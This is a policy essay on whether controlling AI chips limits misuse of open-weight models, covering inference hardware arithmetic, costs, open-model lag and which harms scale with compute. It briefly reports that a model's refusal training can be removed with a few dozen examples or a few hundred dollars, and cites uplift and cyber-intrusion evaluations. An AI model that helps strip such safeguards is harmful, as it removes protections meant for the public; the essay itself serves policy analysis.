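# Whether controlling access to computing power limits the misuse of open AI models

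## The argument that chips can be controlled where open models cannot

A large AI model is in practice a very big file of numbers. A developer produces the numbers by training the model, a long computation over huge amounts of text, code or images. Anyone who has the file and suitable computer chips can then run the model. Some developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others, including Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, put the file on the internet, where a criminal or a foreign army can download it as easily as a university can.

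Chips are harder to get than model files. Only a few firms can make the kind that large models need, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Some people conclude that a state that controls the chip supply can tolerate open models, because hostile users (anyone who runs a model to do harm) will have the file but lack the machines to exploit it. The alternative is to act against the models themselves, which Washington was considering by July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on the Chinese laboratories that publish them.

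### What a developer gives away

Engineers call the numbers in the file weights, or parameters. Together they determine what the model does with a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

That is less than "open source" means for ordinary software. An open-source program comes with its source code, the instructions a programmer wrote, so others can read how it works and rebuild it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a developer who publishes them may keep the training data and training code secret. Outsiders can then use and modify the model but can't recreate it from scratch, though for many purposes they don't need to. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* says that people who build agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, can set the model up as they like without the training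 data. The missing data wouldn't stop a hostile user from doing the same.

Downloading a model also differs from paying to use one over the internet. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, puts the weight of his definition on local execution, that is, on running and adapting the model without any continuing dependence on a provider. A company that hosts a model can watch what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. Once people run the model on their own machines, no company is in a position to do any of this. The model's own trained habit of refusing dangerous requests gives little protection, because its new owner can train the habit away. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough. (He adds that researchers have done the same to closed models whose providers let customers adjust them, in one case for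 under $0.20.)

A developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July from more than 200 companies and organisations, argues against restricting open weights but concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, disputed other parts of the letter a few days later but agreed that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

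A government can have a hosted model turned off and on again, but it has no such control over downloaded copies of an open model such as GLM-5.2. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which any business can download and run on its own hardware.

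A government could try to stop the publication of model weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, considers outright prohibitions, export controls, licences, and staged release, in which access widens as evidence about the risks comes in. The agency also notes that if other countries able to build such models keep publishing them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. This limitation is why there is interest in controlling chips.

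### Making a model and running it

Training produces a model's weights. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question. Both use computing power, or compute (the chips and the operations they perform), but in very different amounts.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give figures from which one can work out the size of the difference. They put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a FLOP being one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of that period, can perform at most about 990 trillion of these a second, and they assume that a training run achieves 30% of the maximum. The chip time needed is then

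2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.3 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 19 million chip-hours. That is 10,000 chips working for eleven weeks. At the $5.60 per chip-hour they use, the bill comes to roughly $100 million. Running a single copy of a trained model takes, on their estimate, perhaps a few dozen chips.

In total, inference uses more compute than training because so many people run models so often. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

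A shortage of chips could stop a hostile user from making a powerful model or from running one that already exists. With an open-weight model, somebody else has already paid for the training, and the user only has to run it. Running it still takes computing power, however, so *release* is not quite the same as *access*. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the two and lists the computing infrastructure needed to serve the weights among the conditions for access. Efforts to limit misuse through chips rely on that condition.

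### Four properties of chips

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, give the standard account of why chips are easier to govern than any other input to AI. They attribute this to four properties.

Large collections of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. However, the owner may have built it underground, and satellite images do not reveal which programs the machines are running.

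Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it. A chip also has finite throughput, so the capacity one person uses is unavailable to everyone else. Published information has neither property. In the 1970s, for example, the US government failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method, once its inventors had described it.

An inspector can count chips and state the speed, memory and bandwidth of each, which makes them easier to measure than a country's stock of talented researchers.

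Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia, an American firm, had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuits onto silicon. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate its production. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has had to buy or smuggle most of its HBM from abroad, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*.

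Controls would also need to cover only a small share of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could in principle control them without restricting the chips in phones, cars and games consoles. Sastry and colleagues rate the trained model on the same properties as chips, and it scores low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability.

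A single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, which makes the computers running it extremely difficult to find, according to the paper. This is one of the main reasons the paper gives for having governments monitor the development of powerful models, since policing every use looks hopeless. A footnote adds that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially where the weights are freely available, which describes open-weight models almost exactly.

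They expect chip controls to become less effective over time. Each year, better algorithms reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of performance, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every two to two and a half years. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Altering a finished model takes even less compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor. People who want chips badly will smuggle them, rent them, or use larger numbers of worse ones, and a country cut off from supply has a strong incentive to build its own.

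Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving consumer hardware alone, largely out of concern for privacy and the concentration of power. They accept that many capabilities, some of them risky, will therefore come within reach of "ungovernable" compute, and they propose using the large, governable clusters to develop defences in time. Their paper is good support for the claim that states can control big concentrations of chips. They do not claim that hostile users will be unable to run open models, which would need a further argument.

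### The direct argument

Set out in full, the further argument has four premises.

1. Running a capable open model needs scarce hardware.
2. The harm in question needs much of that hardware.
3. Hostile users cannot get it by another route.
4. The controlling states keep command of the supply.

If all four are true, a hostile user who has downloaded the weights still cannot do the harm, or cannot do it on the scale he wants. All four must be true of the same user and the same harm.

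The premise about scarce hardware depends on what "capable" means. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on consumer machines, and Gomes points to the Qwen3.5 family, which appeared in February 2026 with small versions ready for local use. Compression here mostly means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and loses some quality. The disagreement is over whether these compressed models are good enough to be dangerous.

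The argument assumes that causing harm takes many chips, which is more plausible for some kinds of misuse than others. Monitoring a whole population through its phones and cameras would require many chips running every day, but designing a pathogen might not. Sastry and colleagues imagine a successor to today's biological models that could identify a new pathogen with a small amount of inference, and once someone has a design, it can spread without any chips.

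The premise about other routes concerns every route except buying controlled chips openly: remote access (renting chips in a distant data centre, or paying for a model that someone else hosts), stolen accounts, and diversion, in which controlled chips reach a buyer who could not lawfully have bought them. The premise about command of supply may be true this year and false in ten years, depending mostly on Chinese chipmaking.

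Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has come closest to making the direct argument in public. In an essay reported by TIME, he wrote that so long as everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute." This claim is weaker than the conclusion of the four premises. Zuckerberg accepts that bad actors will run the models, but expects governments and institutions to run more of them and win. He therefore has to assume that defence improves with compute at least as fast as attack does, which is not one of the four premises.

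Amodei doubts that this holds in biology. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist whom TIME quotes against Zuckerberg, objects that some large actors are not benevolent.

Others reject the reliance on chips itself. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that people will get round any single control, so it recommends combining thresholds on training compute, restrictions on what users may run and at what scale, and checks on who rents from the cloud. Gomes thinks hardware is the right place to intervene but opposes denying access to it. He would have chips attest to what they are running, so that weights could circulate widely under supervision. The signatories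 of the July letter oppose restrictions on open weights on the grounds that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and they do not mention export controls.

### The indirect argument

A shortage of chips might also limit misuse by keeping the open models themselves weaker. However many chips a hostile user has, he can only download what somebody has published, and publishers who are short of chips will have trained less dangerous models.

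The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years. A developer who cannot buy the chips therefore falls behind. Many of the leading publishers of open weights are Chinese, and the export rules target China, so open models should trail the best closed ones. The usual measure of this gap is the open-model lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in one that anyone can download.

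Amodei is the most prominent advocate of this argument. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, so he wants to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He adds that hampering the training of models beyond the reach of US law also helps indirectly against cyberattacks and biological attacks by others. He opposes banning open weights, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He concedes that Chinese developers can use distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to get much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow and come within a few months of the American frontier.

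The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that the firm's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The foundation expects the American lead to grow as the chips that Chinese firms stockpiled wear out. CEPA, another think tank, states the underlying belief most strongly, arguing that whoever has the most compute will very likely decide who wins the AI race.

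Brookings (2025) took the opposing view days after DeepSeek's models startled the American industry, arguing that chip controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less computing power. An article in Just Security accepts that the controls impose costs and delays but argues that they can no longer determine who leads, because open releases and the communities that adapt them have spread innovation around the world.

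### Four meanings of "limit", and four users

Some of this disagreement may be about words. Controlling chips could *prevent* a misuse entirely. It could *limit the scale*, so that a gang sends ten thousand tailored fraud messages a day instead of ten million. It could *delay* the misuse, which helps if defenders use the time to repair their software or stock vaccines, but does little if they don't. Or it could *deter* the misuse by making it more expensive or more likely to get the user caught, though a hostile user could still decide to go on. Just Security's article rejects control as a way of settling who leads but accepts that it causes delay and expense. Someone who wanted only the delay could agree with the article and still favour the policy.

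The answer also depends on who is trying to misuse the model. A lone novice has an ordinary computer, a payment card and no training in biology or hacking. He needs one copy of the model to supply the knowledge he lacks. A criminal group has money and some skill, and is willing to use stolen accounts. Because it works for profit, a higher price may change its behaviour where a legal ban would not.

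A state hacking group is patient, chooses its targets, and can use whatever its government owns, so open weights may add less to what it can already do. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* makes the general point that a state like China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller and non-state actors probably rely more on open ones.

A military is the most demanding of the four. It would want to use large numbers of models for years in its drones, planning and intelligence work, and it could hardly rely on renting chips from another country during a war.

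## How much hardware an open model needs

The direct argument depends on the premise that running a capable open model requires scarce hardware. Anyone can test this for a particular model with some arithmetic, because developers publish the model's size. A machine needs enough memory to hold the model and must read that memory fast enough to produce text at a useful speed. The raw calculating power of AI chips matters less, at least for someone running a single copy for personal use.

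### Memory

A computer has to keep all of a model's weights at hand while it works. The space they take is

weight memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

because eight bits make a byte. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for an uncompressed model, 27 billion parameters take 54 GB. Quantisation to 4 bits brings that down to 13.5 GB. Real files come out a little larger, since a 4-bit format also has to store scaling factors for groups of weights, and engineers usually keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, therefore reckons with 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, or 14.6 GB for the same model.

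The text in progress needs memory too. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word), and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the computer stores intermediate results for every token so far. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the text. For a typical model and 8,000 tokens, Epoch puts the cache at about 7 GB, and it allows another 2 GB for the software that runs the model. The full sum is

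memory needed = weights + cache + overhead.

For 27 billion parameters, that comes to 14.6 + 7.1 + 2.1 = 23.8 GB, which just fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB, which raises the limit to about 40 billion parameters.

These limits are somewhat generous. Models that reason at length before they answer can average 20,000 tokens of output, which Epoch estimates would increase the cache to about 16 GB. The 27-billion-parameter model would then need nearly 33 GB, a little more than even the RTX 5090 has, so a model that fits on a card for a short conversation may not fit for a long task. A user can shrink the cache, or move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory and accept slower output.

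### Speed

The number of calculations is easy to estimate:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

The chip does one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses. This estimate leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which is small unless the text is long.

Many models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for each token. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. All the experts must still be in memory, because the next token may require different ones.

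Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them per token, so each token takes about 208 billion operations. An H100 running at 30% of its maximum, the rate assumed earlier for training, can do enough arithmetic for about 1,400 tokens per second, which is more than one person at a keyboard needs.

He won't get that many either. Before the chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch the active weights from memory, and it has to do so again for every token. The speed for a single user is therefore

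tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read in a second. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives 3.35 TB a second for the H100. A dense model that occupies 15 GB can then produce at most 223 tokens a second on that chip. Apple's best laptop of 2026 reads 614 GB a second, and the same division gives 41. People read at something like five or six tokens a second, so either machine is fast enough for a conversation.

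The formula gives a ceiling, and real speeds can fall well short of it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports speeds for Apple's previous chip, which reads 546 GB a second. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 40 GB per token, so its ceiling is about 14 tokens a second, and it reached 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active, so its ceiling is close to 200 tokens a second. It reached 40 to 60, which is still several times faster than the smaller model.

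A company that hosts models can get around the bandwidth limit by fetching each weight once and applying it to many customers' conversations at the same time, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Similarly, when a model reads a long document, it can apply each weight to many tokens at once because all the tokens are there from the start. K3 needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to read 100,000 tokens of source code, or 70 seconds on an H100. A hostile user who runs a private copy gets this benefit when the model reads long documents but not when it writes answers, so each page he generates ties up far more hardware than it would at a busy provider.

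### About 30 billion parameters

Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, occupies 15 GB when quantized to 4 bits, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, and Google's Gemma 4 31B occupies 17 GB. Either fits on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, with enough memory left to process a fair amount of text.

These small models are capable by the standards of even a year or two ago. The article compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. On one fixed version of the index, Qwen3.6 27B scores 46 and Gemma 4 31B scores 39. Meta's Llama 3 70B, the article's choice for the best open model a laptop could run in May 2024, scores 10. These scores are for full-precision copies. According to the article, a 4-bit copy of a dense model typically loses one to three points, which is much less than the gain over two years.

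A user with a slower machine can choose a small mixture-of-experts model instead. Qwen3.6 35B A3B takes 19 GB and scores 43. Only about 3 billion of its parameters are active for each token (hence "A3B"), so the machine has much less to read.

### About 120 billion parameters

gpt-oss-120B takes 63 GB. It fits on a single H100, which has 80 GB, and leaves 17 GB for the cache and the software. OpenAI published the model in a 4-bit format to begin with, so someone who runs it privately gives up almost nothing in quality.

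The user doesn't need an H100, the sort of chip that export controls target. The model reached 40 to 60 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, which its processor and graphics hardware share. Apple has offered MacBook Pros with that much memory since 2023.

Heavier compression lets the laptop run even larger models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. A programmer who goes by antirez shrank the file to 80.8 GB by storing the model's experts at roughly 2 bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at 8. At full precision the model scores 47, one point above Qwen3.6 27B. The compressed copy must score somewhat lower, and may well score below Qwen3.6 27B.

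The laptop also handles long texts poorly. According to the article, generation slows by 30 to 50% past about 10,000 tokens, and the bigger mixture-of-experts models become marginal past 64,000. Users will hardly notice these limits when they want an explanation of something, but they will notice them when they want the model to work through a large program for hours.

gpt-oss-120B itself scores only 33, well below the much smaller and newer Qwen3.6 27B. A model's size fixes the hardware it needs, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do unless one also knows when somebody trained it.

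### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for web-interface coding, according to The Wire China. Moonshot AI's page on the model, *Kimi K3*, reports scores close to those of the best closed models on many tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, K3 scores 88.3, against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It is further behind on some others, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scores 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scores 53.3. Although these are the developer's own comparisons, a hostile user who wanted a model near the frontier would have good reason to download K3.

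At exactly 4 bits, 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 TB. Divided among chips of 80 GB, that is 17.5, so at least 18 H100s.

The published files need slightly more, roughly 1.6 TB, because the Moonshot AI model has 96 of them at about 17 GB each. Moonshot's description and Nvidia's page for the model both give the format as MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Users disagree about this in *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, where one says that the weights are 16-bit and another says that they are already 4-bit, but 16-bit weights would take 5.6 TB. Since Moonshot adapted K3 to the 4-bit format during training, a user can't assume that another fourfold reduction would be easy.

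The weights take up 1.6 TB, which fills 20 or 21 H100s, and a user in the thread also gives the figure of 21. The cache needs additional memory, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a realistic minimum is three servers, with 24 chips and 1.92 TB of memory in total.

Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 268 GB of usable memory, so six of them can hold the model's weights. Moonshot's page lists a Dell B300 server among the compatible machines, and its eight chips have 2.1 TB in total.

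Moonshot has published no minimum hardware requirement, according to Northflank, a company that sells cloud hosting. It recommends 64 or more chips for production, meaning a service with many customers. A hostile user who runs one copy and accepts slower output could manage with far fewer.

Without data-centre chips, a user could run K3 on a machine with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole model, but it would be slow. K3 has to read about 56 GB for each token. If the machine read its memory at 400 GB a second, as Apple's best laptop chip did in 2023, it would produce at most seven tokens a second, which is about as fast as a person reads. But K3 always reasons before it answers, which adds tokens, and Moonshot ran all its tests with the reasoning effort at maximum. At seven tokens a second, an answer of 20,000 tokens would take about 47 minutes. A user could wait that long for one answer,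 but it would take weeks for the model to try something, look at the result and try again several hundred times.

The user in the thread who counted 21 H100s thinks that 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia, are the most cost-effective way to run K3. He doesn't say how fast K3 runs on them, and a forum post is weak evidence that the setup works well. Still, his post suggests that the scarce chips are needed more for running K3 quickly than for running it at all.

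Compressing K3 as much as antirez compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, to an average of about 2.3 bits per weight, would shrink it to roughly 800 GB. Holding it would still take the memory of around ten H100s, or six times the laptop's memory.

### What the hardware costs

The table gives the cost of hardware that can hold each model. The costs are for chips only, except for gaming cards, whose prices include everything but the computer they plug into.

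| Model | Total / active parameters | Weights | Hardware | Price to buy | Price to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion / 27 billion | 15 GB | one RTX 5090 | under $2,500 | $5.60 an hour (on one H100) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion / 5.1 billion | 63 GB | one H100 | $26,000 | $5.60 an hour |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | about 1.6 TB | 24 H100s | $624,000 | $134 an hour |

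The purchase prices are from 2025, and the H100 price is Epoch AI's estimate of what buyers typically paid. The rents use the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024, so they indicate only the order of magnitude of what a provider would charge today. At that rate, renting the chips for K3 costs about $3,200 a day, and the total rent would take more than six months to reach the purchase price.

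Using B300s is probably cheaper. According to Epoch's figures, the GB300, a close relative of the B300, has 3.8 times the H100's performance and 2.3 times its performance per dollar, which implies a price of about $42,000. Eight chips at that price would cost about $340,000, not including the server, electricity and a skilled operator.

Gaming cards are the cheapest way to buy fast memory, at about $78 per GB compared with $325 for the H100. Fifty-one of them would have enough memory to hold K3's weights and would cost $128,000. But they lack the fast links that let data-centre chips work as one machine, and few people could power that many at home.

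Hardware prices have moved in both directions. The H100 is ageing, and Epoch's estimate of its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Memory, however, has become scarcer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the most expensive part of an AI chip. The companies that make this memory also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips raised prices in all of those industries. That December, a Micron executive called the mismatch between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the business. People who want to run models at home are mostly paying for memory, so a continued shortage could push the gaming card and the large laptop above their 2025 prices. Those prices would have to rise a great deal before the hardware for a 27-billion-parameter model became unaffordable.

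Altering an open model, its safeguards included, costs a negligible fraction of training it, as Gomes points out.

### How long the frontier takes to reach a gaming card

The calculations so far apply to the models of 2026, but the hardware needed to reach a given score falls over time. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an open model running on a single gaming card reaches a given score 6 to 12 months after the best model of any kind does.

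Epoch used the memory sum above to find the largest model that the best card of each period could hold. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch then fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the strongest open models under the limit, fitted another to those of the best models overall, and measured the average gap between the lines. The smaller open models lagged by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

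OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74% in July 2025. By August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which scored 85%.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If so, a chip shortage can't keep that capability away from owners of gaming computers for long.

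That claim is stronger than the measurements support. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, the only one of the four measures not based on exam questions, shows the longest lag, which is consistent with this warning. The other three are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

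Moonshot's own comparisons are a further reason to distrust exam scores, because they show that two models can be nearly level on science questions and far apart on extended work. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, K3 scores 93.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scores 91.2. On two software engineering tests, K3 leads by 67.5 to 46.2 (DeepSWE) and 42 to 13 (SWE-Marathon). A small model that has caught up on the exam may still be far behind on the extended tasks a hacker would want to delegate.

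The evidence since August 2025 mostly points to continued fast progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* extends the record to May 2026 on a different machine, the 128 GB MacBook, and finds that the top score among models it could run rose from 10 to 47 in two years. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a doubling time means little on an index whose zero point is arbitrary. Some of its model choices are also doubtful. Its pick for March 2025 is a Llama model that scores lower than its pick for the previous October, although Alibaba's QwQ-32B was already out and, in Epoch's data, scored nearly twice as high on the index as an earlier Qwen model of the same size. These problems don't affect the large gap between the first and last scores.

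A study by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI compared answers from local and frontier models. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, reports that the best local model won or tied against a frontier model 23.2% of the time in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The frontier model still won more than a quarter of the time in 2025, and those cases may include much of what a hostile user can't do alone.

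Ahmad Osman forecasts a longer lag than Epoch estimates. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineering conference, Osman (2026) expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. He speaks for a local AI company, so he has little reason to overstate the wait. GLM-5.2 was also not the world's strongest model at its release. If Osman is right, the lag for a model that people value mainly for long practical tasks is well over a year.

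The largest open models are much closer to the frontier than those that run on a gaming card. By Epoch AI's measure, they have been about four months behind it since January 2026. Models that run on a gaming card take time to catch up with them, and during that time the larger models' weights are public but few people own a machine that can run them well.

### Which models need scarce hardware

So the premise is false for models of about 30 billion parameters, and also for models of about 120 billion unless the user insists on a data-centre chip. It holds for K3 and others of its size if the user needs them to run at working speed, which means buying or renting several hundred thousand dollars' worth of chips. A lone novice couldn't afford to buy them. A successful criminal group might buy them if the returns were good enough, and a state could easily afford them.

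How much protection this gives depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through a particular piece of laboratory work, hardware requirements protect only until a small model reaches that level, perhaps a year or two after a frontier model does. But if the danger lies in having a better model than the defenders have, as it may in hacking, a model that runs on a gaming card and only matches last year's frontier is much less useful to an attacker, and the best open model will probably keep needing hardware that most people don't have.

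## Which harmful uses grow with computing power

Some harmful uses require only one running copy of a capable model, while one copy is nearly useless for others. Whether a harm requires a lot of scarce hardware, as the direct argument assumes, depends on how it comes about.

Some harmful uses require only one good answer. If someone asks how to make a weapon and gets sound advice that he can follow, more answers add nothing. Other uses allow repeated attempts at a single goal. A hacker who wants to get into one company's network can fail several times and still succeed, so each extra attempt his computing power allows raises his chances. Mass intrusion, fraud, persuasion and surveillance form a third group because they do more harm when they reach more networks or people.

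### Advice

The best evidence on advice comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

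Four people with models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain. The people with models got further on average. A larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others). Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to a model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

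Nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The task was also easier than in real life in one respect, since participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

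The result shows that advice from mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It does not show how much a 2026 model would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained person who can spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for gaming cards is right, the trial probably tested models about as capable as those a private user could run at home by the middle of 2026.

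Participants in the trial used little text, which is its most relevant finding for chip controls. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. A laptop running a 15 GB model at 41 tokens a second, the maximum speed calculated earlier, could produce that many in nine and a half hours. Heavier users did not do measurably better at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers checked this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

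A user with more chips could also let the model think longer about each answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by giving leading models much larger token budgets than usual on seven sets of tasks. The set closest to practical advice is HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to grade how well a model handles a medical conversation. All six models tested on it stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by about 12 percentage points when the budget went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. At 41 tokens a second, 5 million tokens take a day and a half, so even this gain doesn't need a data centre, although a laptop-sized model would start from a lower score.

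Asking many times helps only if the user can recognise the best reply. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a HealthBench budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of answers above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%, but an automatic grader picked the best answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, and novices who can't tell could get many more answers without benefiting.

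### Repeated attempts on one network

A hacker usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, because he is either in the network or he isn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail.

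The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a rate similar to p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If p is 0.3, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

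Mythos Preview is a closed model that no hostile user can download, so the figure only illustrates how repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

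| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | over 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

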